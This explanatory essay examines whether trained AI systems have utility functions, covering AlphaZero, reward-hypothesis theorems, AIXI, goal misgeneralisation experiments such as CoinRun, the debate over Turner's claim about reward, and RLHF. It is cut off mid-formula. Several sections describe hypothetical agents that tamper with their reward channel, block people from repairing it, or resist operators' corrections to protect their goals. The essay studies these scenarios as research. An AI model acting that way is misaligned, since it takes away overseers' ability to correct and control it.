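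A program fast enough to follow every line of play to the end of the game would store the three scores in one place. If an engineer changed the 0 to 0.4, the program would switch from a to b on its next move. It would work the same way as the umbrella program with stored utilities.

In AlphaZero, the same edit would affect only the simulations that reach a finished game. In the others, the program relies on v, which it learned through self-play using the old scores. An engineer can't correct v with a formula, because the same value can represent different chances of winning, drawing and losing. A value of 0.3 might represent move a's prospects, or a 30% chance of a win and a 70% chance of a draw. With draws at 0.4, the first is worth 0.34 and the second 0.58.

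The engineer would therefore have to retrain the value estimates on new games, scored the new way, because a program rewarded for draws steers towards different positions. The move probabilities would need retraining too, because they imitate searches that used the old scores. Until the retraining was finished, the program would play endgames largely by the new scores and openings by the old ones. The engineer would also have to decide what a draw is worth to the opponent, because if it is worth 0.4 to both sides, the game is no longer zero-sum.

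AlphaZero does consult its objective when it acts, then, but mostly through a learned estimate of it.

### When rewards add up to a utility

Chess gives one score at the end. In many other tasks, a system receives a reward at every step, and its objective is the sum of these rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out exactly which preferences can be represented this way.

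Their outcomes are histories, which are sequences of steps, each consisting of what the agent observed and what it did. If an agent's preferences between gambles over histories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history h has a utility u(h). We can then define the reward for each new step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. This reward may depend on the agent's whole history, whereas reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step.

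Bowling and colleagues prove that the preferences have a Markov reward exactly when they also satisfy a fifth axiom. The utility then takes the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t·h is the step t followed by the history h, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 on whatever comes afterwards. The empty history has a utility of 0. With a constant discount of 0.9, for example, three steps with rewards of 2, 0 and 5 have a utility of 2 + 0.9 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 6.05.

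The fifth axiom, which concerns timing, requires that putting the same step t in front of any two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by the same factor, γ(t). If γ is 1 and a coin toss decides whether the agent gets a wonderful holiday or a dull one, the agent must not care which of the two has an hour's wait before it. If γ is below 1, the wait shrinks the difference between the holidays, but it can never make the dull one better. Somebody who wants curry for dinner unless they had curry for lunch breaks the axiom, because eating curry for lunch reverses their preference between dinners.

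The theorem determines r only up to multiplication by a positive number, so adding a constant to every reward can change the preferences. In the earlier game, adding a constant made wandering about preferable to finishing.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, derive a similar formula from a weaker requirement, that the past never changes how possible futures are ranked. The multiplier can then be any positive number, including one above 1, so a step can make everything after it count for more. They propose a more general kind of decision problem that allows this.

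### Goals that no reward of this kind captures

If a reward is a restricted form of utility function, there should be some goals it can't express. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that there are in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the agent's state is its position. The four acceptable policies are always going north, south, east or west, but no Markov reward makes all four better than every other policy.

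A smaller version, modelled on another of their examples, shows why. A robot passes through two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. The designer wants one press of each colour, in either order. Let R₁ and B₁ be the rewards for pressing red and blue in the first room, and R₂ and B₂ the rewards in the second. The acceptable policies earn R₁ + B₂ and B₁ + R₂, and the unacceptable ones earn R₁ + R₂ and B₁ + B₂. Whatever the four rewards are, both pairs have the same total. If each acceptable policy earns 10, the unacceptable ones earn 20 between them, so at least one of them earns 10 or more.

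A utility function over whole histories can express the goal by giving 1 to a history with both colours and 0 to the others. A Markov reward can express it too if the second room has a lamp showing which button the robot pressed in the first, since the reward can then depend on that earlier press.

Such goals are not rare, at least in small artificial environments. For each of many settings, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. I wouldn't read too much into the exact proportions, because nobody chooses goals at random. One of their examples depends on what an agent would do in a state it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues find that kind of failure unsatisfying, and it can't arise if goals are preferences over what actually happens.

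Researchers have looked for richer ways to state a goal. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that rewards with several components can characterise every set of deterministic policies, except in degenerate cases. For the robot, one component might count red presses and another blue ones. But *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives and argues that none is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

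*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) raises a more philosophical objection. The completeness axiom requires that any two experiences, such as a walk on the beach and eating breakfast, be ranked or judged equally good. Some philosophers think that goods like happiness and justice can't be compared, but a designer who writes down a reward has to put such goods on one scale anyway. The independence axiom also rules out some attitudes to risk that people have.

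This objection applies to utility functions in general, not just to rewards. It seems to me strong as a warning to designers, whose values may not fit into one number. It is weaker against the claim that a given machine has a utility function, because the machine's preferences may be simpler than its designer's. AlphaZero, for example, only has to compare wins, draws and losses.

### Different rewards, same best play

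A single score at the end of a long game gives a program little feedback to learn from, so designers sometimes add rewards along the way. If they do this carelessly, they change the goal. Suppose a designer adds 0.1 to the reward for each point of material captured, on the usual scale where a queen counts 9, a rook 5 and a bishop or knight 3. If the program takes a queen, two rooks and a bishop and then loses, it gets 2.2 − 1 = 1.2, which is more than it would get for a quick win without captures.

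Abel and colleagues credit a safe method to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. In potential-based reward shaping, the designer gives each position a number Φ, its potential, and pays the change in potential at every move. Let Φ be 0.1 times the program's lead in material, and 0 once the game is over. Taking a knight now earns 0.3. Losing a knight in return costs 0.3, and so does ending the game while still a knight ahead. The extra payments in a game from s₀ to s_T add up to

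[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because everything in between cancels. Material is level at the start, so the total is 0 for every complete game. With a discount γ, the designer pays γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′, and the same cancellation occurs.

The program gets different rewards on almost every move, but the best way to play is the same as before. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows only a change of scale, because the two rewards disagree about unfinished games. If a game stops while the program is a knight ahead, the shaped reward totals 0.3 and the original totals 0. The two rewards agree about all complete games from the usual starting position, and only those games matter for choosing the best policy.

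An observer watching a perfect player could therefore never tell which of these reward functions had trained it. The choice may still matter a good deal during learning, since the designer adds the extra rewards to make some habits easier to learn.

### Maximising a signal or a result

AlphaZero plans within the rules of a board game. AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined, plans in any environment a computer could simulate. Nobody can run AIXI, because it requires infinite computation, but it shows what a pure reward maximiser would be.

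At each step AIXI receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could have produced all its inputs so far, and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that simpler explanations count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected total of future reward. Suppose only two programs fit the past, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter program gets four times the weight of the longer one, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. An action that brings a total reward of 10 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer one has an expected reward of 8. An action that brings 5 under the shorter program and 10 under the longer one has an expected reward of 6, so AIXI takes the first action.

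This program does have a utility function, since it ranks futures, calculates expectations and acts on them. But it ranks futures by the numbers it receives on its reward channel, regardless of what happens in the outside world.

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) contrasts agents of this kind, which maximise reward, with agents that maximise a utility function over possible futures. A reward maximiser has reason to predict the people who send its rewards, and perhaps to manipulate them. An agent whose utility function counts games of chess has no such reason, unless manipulating people leads to more chess. At least some writers on catastrophe drew this distinction early on. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets aside "today's reinforcement learning agents" and considers future systems with a utility function over states of affairs.

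Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a clever reward maximiser would interfere with its own reward signal, because its evidence about its goal is ambiguous. For example, if a robot gets a high reward whenever the office is tidy, its records are consistent with the goal being either a tidy office or the arrival of the number.

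Suppose (the figures are invented) that the robot usually gets a reward of 0.9 a day, has 1,000 days left, and gives the second explanation a probability of 10%. If it carries on tidying, it expects a total reward of 900. It could instead spend a day rewiring the channel to deliver 1 a day. If the second explanation is right, its total will be 1,000. If the first is right, it will lose a day's reward and go back to tidying, for a total of 899.1. The expected value of trying is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 899.1 = 909.2, so it tries. Since the robot learns from whatever number arrives, the experiment confirms the second explanation. From then on, it has reason to stop people from repairing the channel. In the University of Oxford's interview-style account of the paper, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete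 humans for resources such as energy.

The argument assumes that the agent thinks of the second explanation, gives it a non-negligible probability, and loses little by testing it. It also assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, has actions varied enough to reach the channel, and can defeat anyone who objects. AlphaZero does not meet the first assumption, because its simulations contain board positions and legal moves, and no legal move alters the scoring or switches off the computer. It protects its queen, which helps it win in most positions, but it cannot consider protecting its power supply. Even a system that clearly maximises a utility function will not resist shutdown if its model of the world does not include shutdown.

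For trained systems, I find the assumption about the second explanation the most doubtful. A person can know that a drug would feel better than anything in their life and still refuse it, because they judge that future by what they care about now. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter turn a similar idea into a design principle in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. The agent uses its current reward function to evaluate every plan, including plans that would change that function. Rewriting the function then brings no benefit as judged by the current one.

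This removes one danger but may introduce another. An agent that judges all futures by its present function may resist its operators' attempts to correct it, as Omohundro's chess robot did when somebody tried to add checkers to its function.

### Is planning an exception?

In an essay on reward, the researcher Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not in general produce systems that aim at reward. Programs like AlphaZero look like an exception. Critics of the essay reply that systems that plan are too important to treat as a minor exception. The dispute involves three separate arguments.

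The longer AlphaZero's search runs, the more of its lines end in finished games, which the rules score correctly. In the limit, the network's mistakes have no effect. This counts against the claim that AlphaZero pursues only its own learned estimate, which could have come to overvalue captures. On this view, the network supplies shortcuts for a calculation about winning, and they do not change what is calculated. Go programs of this type were known for giving up territory when they were ahead, because they maximised the chance of winning and ignored the margin.

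I think this is right about the direction but too strong about actual programs. At 80,000 positions a second, AlphaZero examines under five million positions in a minute, a tiny fraction of a chess game's possibilities. In the opening, nearly every value comes from the network. Silver and colleagues worry that a search that simply picked the best position it found would tend to pick the one the network most overrated, and they suggest that averaging over many positions lets the errors cancel out. AlphaZero plans with the result itself when its search reaches the end of the game, and otherwise with a good but fallible estimate of it.

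Another argument is that ordinary reinforcement learning can create a planner inside a network. The policy that learned to turn left at a junction keeps turning left after the reward moves to the right. Suppose engineers instead train a network, with its recent rewards as an input, on many junctions where the reward sometimes switches sides. This network can learn to try the other side after a few failures, and it will still do so when its parameters are frozen after training. It adjusts its behaviour to get reward, although nobody programmed a search. Whether training produces this behaviour depends on the tasks, the inputs and the size of the network, so knowing the training algorithm is not enough to rule it out.

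The remaining argument is that planning is useful, so developers will keep building systems that plan, and so far they have. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in full in 2025, searches for mathematical proofs much as AlphaZero searches for moves. A network suggests steps and judges unfinished proofs, and a program checks the finished ones. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released the same year, includes a robot planner with a learned model of how actions change a scene. A user gives it a picture of the desired result, and it looks for actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture.

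Unlike AlphaZero, V-JEPA 2 has separate objectives for training and planning. It learned its model by predicting video, so its training objective ranks predictions, as a language model's does. When it plans, it ranks outcomes by their distance from a picture the user provides. A new picture changes the robot's planning objective without retraining.

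## A maze agent that learns a different goal from its reward

Unlike AlphaZero, most policies trained by reinforcement learning do not use their training objective to choose actions. Such a policy can earn high reward throughout training and still pursue a different goal.

Vladimir Mikulik's essay *Utility ≠ Reward* uses a maze example to illustrate how an agent could learn a goal that differs from its reward. Engineers reward the agent for reaching the exit door, which happens to be red in every training maze. They then freeze the policy and move the agent to new mazes, where the exits are blue and there are red objects elsewhere. The agent might still find the exits, or it might walk into walls. It might also navigate each maze competently but go to a red object instead of the exit.

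Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, write the two possible goals as functions:

| What the agent reaches | "Reach a door" | "Reach something red" |
|---|---|---|
| Red door (training) | 1 | 1 |
| Blue door (test) | 1 | 0 |
| Red object (test) | 0 | 1 |

The functions agree about every training maze, so an agent that maximises either one gets full reward there.

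Hubinger and colleagues call the training objective the base objective. They call a trained network a mesa-optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally, and they call this internal objective the mesa-objective. A network might go to red objects without any such search, so they also define a behavioural objective, which is whatever the system's behaviour appears to optimise. This is an as-if utility function, and every system has one. Even a bottle cap's behaviour maximises a function that assigns 1 to what the cap does and 0 to anything else. A fitted function is therefore interesting only if it predicts what the system will do in new situations.

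### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran a real version of the thought experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, enough variety to stop it from memorising sequences of moves.

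The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the training reward. This differs from specification gaming, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, because the CoinRun agent scored badly on its training reward.

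The coin may have had some influence on the agent's behavior. The trained agent missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see coins, which would still run into some by accident. However, *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, suggests that the small advantage of its own standard agent may have come only from learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

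Langosco and colleagues also built a maze game in which the agent has to collect keys to open chests and gets a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the on-screen inventory. The agent behaved as if collecting keys were a goal in itself, although keys were useful only for opening chests.

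### Which goal did the agent learn?

The CoinRun agent could have been trying to go right or to reach the wall at the end of the level, since its behaviour fits both goals. It was trained with PPO, which uses two outputs of the network, an actor (the policy) and a critic (an estimate of future reward). Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

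They then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases, the agent went straight through and kept moving right. If the actor had shared the critic's valuation, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

This system has three candidate utility functions. The reward is higher if the agent gets the coin, the critic's estimates are higher at the wall, and the actor behaves as if being further right were better. Only the actor chooses moves in the finished agent, so an argument about what the agent will do next should start from the actor's tendency to go right, which nobody specified and the researchers found by experiment.

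It is also debatable whether going right counts as a goal. To separate goals from habits, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path, one in which it was pursuing some reward function and one in which it was following a fixed rule from observations to actions. By their definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when the first explanation fits better and the reward is low. They checked this definition on paths they constructed in a small grid world. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's former location and 0.07 for a path that imitated an agent getting stuck. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward.

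Langosco and colleagues explicitly do not claim to have found a mesa-optimiser. A policy could run right and jump over obstacles without representing any outcome or comparing any plans. The experiment shows that competent behaviour can be directed at something other than the reward, but it does not show that the agent has a utility function of its own.

### How a reward changes a policy

The simplest form of the policy-gradient update, the basis of methods like PPO, is

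θ ← θ + ηR∇ln π(a | s),

where s is what the policy observes, a is the action it took, π(a | s) is the probability it gave to that action, R is the reward that followed and η is the step size. The last factor, ∇ln π(a | s), is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action more probable.

Take a policy with one parameter that turns left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise turns right. At θ = 0, both actions have a probability of 50%. Suppose it turns left and receives a reward of 1. The slope of ln π for turning left is 1 minus the probability of turning left, or 0.5. With a step size of 1, the new parameter is

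θ = 0 + 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5,

and the probability of turning left rises to 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)) = 62%. If the reward had been 0, nothing would have changed.

The reward R appears in the update but is not among the policy's inputs, which are all in s. (PPO replaces R with a measure of how much better things went than the critic expected, and it limits the size of each change.)

The same arithmetic explains what happens with the red doors. Suppose a policy can walk towards a red door or stay put, and its tendency to walk depends on the sum of two parameters, one for "door" and one for "red". Both start at 0. After one rewarded walk, both rise to 0.5, because the update raises the parameters for both features present equally, regardless of which one mattered. In the test, a blue door and a red ball each score 0.5. The two parameters will stay equal however long training lasts, provided that all doors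 are red and nothing else is.

### What decides between the goals

Real networks rely more on some features of a goal than on others. In another maze that Langosco and colleagues built, an agent learned to go to a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour influenced its choices more than shape did.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned one goal, and the other 96 learned two, one after the other. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

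For each agent, the researchers fitted a score to every object, modelling the probability of choosing A over B as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted, for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would choose more often. The reward had concerned only one or two objects, but the agents behaved roughly as if they ranked all 24.

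These scores are an as-if utility function that predicts new choices. They aren't quite von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, because they come from choices between objects, not gambles. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, as with a utility function, but doubling the scores raises the predicted chance that the agent chooses the higher-scoring object. That chance is 73% when the scores differ by 1 and 88% when they differ by 2.

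In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem. In both cases the reward favoured neither feature, so the difference must come from the network, the images or the rest of the training.

Earlier goals also continued to influence the agent's preferences. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the level is 3 and that shape gets twice as much of any increase as colour. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 2 and "red" a value of 1. If engineers then switch the goal to a black cross, "cross" already supplies 2 of the 3, so training adds only 0.67 to "cross" and 0.33 to "black". The agent now values red three times as much as black, although red objects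 no longer earn any reward.

A version of this model with 57 adjustable constants predicted the preferences of 298 agents better than the four variants it was compared with. The study used one type of network, one training algorithm and simple mazes, and trained each agent only once. If its findings hold more widely, predicting what a system steers towards would require knowing what it had learned before as well as its current reward.

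*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the general problem that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may result in goal misgeneralisation. The paper also discusses an earlier proof that an agent which performs well across many conditions must have learned how its environment works. That proof takes the agent's utility function as given, so it doesn't show which goal an agent will learn.

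Designers can reduce the ambiguity by moving the coin in some training levels, as in 2% of the CoinRun levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes also changing the training objective. Ordinary training maximises average reward. If the coin is at the end of 98% of the levels, a policy that always runs right gets at least 98% of the possible reward, and training may well stop there. The proposed objective is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible policy on a given level. Always running right does badly by this measure, because on some levels it gets no reward. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible under approximate maximisation of average reward but not under approximate minimisation of the largest regret. In grid-world tests, current regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not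 always find the policy that the theory requires. No such method can help if the coin is always at the wall in the designer's levels.

Other researchers have tried to let the agent resolve the ambiguity during testing. Their *CoinRun* agent kept learning in the test levels without reward information, and the paper reports that it generalised to pursuing the coin.

### Reward as a goal and reward as a cause

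Alex Turner draws a broader conclusion in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He argues that training an agent with reward does not by definition make it a reward optimiser, and that it probably won't become one in practice. He also argues that reward is a different kind of object from a utility function.

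The argument against defining a policy's goal as its reward is that a training update makes some actions more probable but leaves open whether the policy represents reward or acts to get it. CoinRun seems to settle this point, because the policy ran past the coin it had been rewarded for reaching, which it could not have done if its goal were reward by definition.

On the second claim, Turner says that a utility function expresses how good outcomes are relative to each other, whereas "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He prefers to view reward as a reinforcement schedule, which is how designers already treat the extra rewards in reward shaping. The two-action example also supports him. If both turns earn a reward of 1, a utility function with those values gives no reason to favour either. The update still raises the probability of whichever turn the policy took to 62%. The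 effects cancel out over many such policies, but each policy acquires a bias.

Still, this seems too strong as a claim about reward in general. A designer can use a reward function to express a preference ordering, and Bowling and colleagues proved which orderings can be expressed this way. AlphaZero's training procedure uses its three scores as a reinforcement schedule, but the same scores can be a utility function for anyone who ranks outcomes by them.

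The prediction about practice depends on what a policy is doing when the reward arrives. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot is presumably processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so the update strengthens those patterns. Turner questions whether the robot would press the button itself once it became clever enough to understand it, since nobody has reinforced it for pursuing button presses. It would also have a reason not to, because it could foresee that pressing the button would change it into something that cares less about rubbish.

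Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that these theorems require the agent to explore every option. People don't become addicted to a drug they have never tried, however rewarding it would be. An AI that tried every action once would soon destroy itself.

In 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from its results without planning through a model of the environment. Planners raise separate issues, and in a discussion under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* he agrees that AIXI does maximise reward, at least in theory. The essay also allows that agents may develop weaker, secondary desires for reward. It mentions a potentially important complication for agents trained on many tasks, since each task strengthens its own habits only some of the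 time, while all of them could strengthen thoughts about reward.

Turner's argument about the button does little to reduce worry about catastrophe, because it assumes that the robot protects its present goal from change, as Omohundro's chess robot did. Such a robot would resist its operators even though it didn't want reward. Turner quotes the researcher Quintin Pope's remark that such an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from using it to alter its values.

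### Does anyone hold the view he attacks?

Some people have believed that a trained agent's goal is to maximise its reward. Turner admits that he believed this himself, even after writing a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory. But the texts he quotes are more ambiguous than he suggests. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Read literally, this states the purpose of the learning but leaves open what the finished policy pursues. A survey he also quotes describes the agent's job as finding a policy that maximises reinforcement. "Agent" there must mean the learning algorithm, since a finished policy doesn't search for a policy.

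Turner's clearest example is a talk by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. Turner says Bengio claimed that trained policies will by default maximise reward even in situations unlike their training, cited the paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, and later appeared to back down. The follow-up essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* derives the danger from six assumptions about agents that plan over the long term, so the paper's conclusion doesn't rest on a definition either.

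The criticism also fits Yudkowsky poorly. His argument for a utility function is about coherent choices and does not depend on reward. Langosco and colleagues also trace public discussion of learned goals that differ from the training objective back to 2016 pieces by him and Paul Christiano.

### Replies to Turner

Critics have replied that training still selects for whatever scores well. They are right in the sense that the algorithm's average update equals the slope of expected reward. In the two-action example, the policy's expected reward is its probability of turning left, and at 50% the slope of that probability is 0.25. The update is 0.5 half the time and 0 the other half, so its average is also 0.25.

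Turner's answer is that selection for reward is equally selection for everything that goes with reward in training. If the agent gets a reward only at the exit and the exit is the only red object, then training favours agents that seek reward, exits or red things to the same degree. This works only while they go together. As soon as some training levels separate them, training favours the agents that follow the reward, as CoinRun's 2% of levels did. If an agent could reach the reward button during training, pressing it would earn reward and become more probable. Turner's advice is to keep the button out of reach until the agent understands what it does. His argument therefore depends on how well designers close off such opportunities. (In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he insists that the 2022 essay was not about specification gaming.)

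Another reply is that the dispute is partly about the word "objective". If it means any criterion for choosing which behaviour to reinforce, then reward is an objective. That is a legitimate use of the word, but it doesn't support an argument about shutdown, which depends on the system having a goal that it acts on itself.

Much of the disagreement disappears if people distinguish the learning algorithm's target, which is expected reward, from the policy's target, which is whatever the policy steers towards. In CoinRun, the algorithm's target was the coin and the policy's was the right-hand side of the screen, so "the agent maximises reward" is true of the algorithm but false of the policy.

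A harder problem for Turner is that a capable policy will probably understand that it is in training and know what reward is. It may then seek reward as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. In humans, the line between wanting something as a means and wanting it for itself is blurry. So if a policy could easily come to seek reward as a means, it seems premature to conclude that it is unlikely to seek reward for its own sake.

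### How much the evolution analogy proves

Turner, Mikulik, and Hubinger and colleagues all cite evolution, which selected humans for reproduction without making reproduction their goal. This is a counterexample to the claim that selecting for something always produces a system that pursues it.

The analogy is much weaker as a forecast than as a counterexample. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. A single counterexample is little evidence of how often the goals of trained networks will differ from their training objectives, or by how much.

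Evolution also differs from reinforcement learning in important ways. Natural selection acts on genes, which do not directly specify most of what a person wants. People learn their goals during their lives, partly from reward signals in the brain, so a human lifetime is a closer match for reinforcement learning than evolution is. The lifetime comparison is less favourable to Turner, who concedes in a footnote that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He adds that he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's learning signal, so the example is only suggestive.

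Engineers can also notice that an agent is running past coins and add levels that correct it, which evolution could not do. But Langosco and colleagues cite work showing that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward if they train on a proxy for it. An easier goal, such as eating rich food, may give more frequent feedback than the real one. Evolution's apparent mistake may therefore have been efficient in the environment where humans evolved, and training could favour proxies for the same reason.

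The most important difference may be whether a system has a concept of the objective that shaped it. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could hardly have adopted it as a goal. The CoinRun agent was in a similar position, because its only input was the pixels of a game. A system trained on text about machine learning can use the concept of reward, and human evolution has no comparable case.

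## A chat assistant trained on human preferences

CoinRun's reward could be stated in one line because a program can detect when a character touches a coin. Nobody can write such a simple rule for judging answers to questions about grief or tax law, so developers ask people to choose between answers, train a network to predict the choices, and use its predictions as the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls this procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the predominant method for aligning large language models. Because the reward is fitted to people's choices, it can more plausibly be called a utility function than most rewards can, but it would be the utility function of those people rather than of the assistant.

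### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) sets out the recipe that the company OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It began with GPT-3, a base model, and had three stages:

1. People wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This gave the starting policy.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. (A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons.) A second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score that predicted these choices.
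3. PPO, the algorithm that trained the CoinRun agent, adjusted the policy to earn higher scores from the reward model, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

The second stage relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which converts a difference in scores into a probability of winning a comparison. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

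P(A ≻ B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Brown and Young fitted the same formula to their maze agents' choices. A 1-point gap between two answers' scores again means the rater chooses the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a 3-point gap means 95%. The loss is logarithmic, as in pretraining. If the model scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.313 when the rater picks A and 1.313 when the rater picks B.

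Rawat traces the formula's use in RLHF back to Daniel McFadden's work on choice in the 1970s. Economists call the formula the binary logit model and use it to estimate how much people value things from what they choose. The reward model is therefore an estimated utility function, in the same sense as the maze agents' scores.

Like those scores, the model's scores are not utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, because the gaps between them measure how reliably raters choose, not what risks they would take. If two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake, nearly every rater will pick the clean one, so the model must score it much higher even if nobody cares much about the mistake. The third stage nevertheless treats the scores as utilities, since it raises their expected value. A policy with an even chance of scoring 3 or 0 averages 1.5, so it beats one that always scores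 1.4, although no rater said whether they would take that gamble.

### Whose preferences?

About 40 contractors made the choices used to train InstructGPT, and they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. They had to guess what the users who sent the prompts wanted. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when they compared answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those qualities were what it really cared about. The reward model therefore did not describe the designers' preferences exactly either.

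Pooling the choices also hides disagreement among raters. If 70% of raters always prefer a formal answer and 30% always prefer a casual one, the fitted gap between the two answers is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The gap would be the same if every rater chose the formal answer 70% of the time.

With three answers, pooling raters' preferences can even reverse a majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank A above B above C, and the other 40% rank B above C above A. If every pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, so B scores higher than A even though most raters prefer A.

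| Comparison | Raters who choose the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

Most raters prefer A to B, but the assistant would learn to favour B because B wins 70% of all its comparisons and A only 60%. Voting theorists call this way of ranking options the Borda count, and Rawat notes that standard reward learning can apply something like it without anyone having chosen it. B may well be the better compromise, since 40% of raters put A last. But the choice between them depends on whose wishes count for how much, which is determined here by a statistical formula.

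Rawat also presents a stronger result from Ge and colleagues. When the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, Bradley–Terry fitting can score one answer above another even if every rater prefers the other. Some newer methods make the rule for combining preferences explicit, such as MaxMin-RLHF, which aims at an egalitarian outcome. All of them still have to combine many people's preferences, so the resulting function may not describe any actual person.

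The function also ranks answers, not states of the world. The reward model receives a prompt and an answer, and a rater sees the same two things. An answer that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine in a confident and considerate tone can get a high score, and what later happens to the patient won't change that score. An agent that preferred patients to be healthy would rank the same answer very low.

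### Why the best policy is not a maximiser

The penalty in the third stage changes what the training asks for. For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy gives to answer y, and π(y) the probability under the new policy. Training tries to raise

J(π) = Σ π(y)r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized.

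To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β)/Z,

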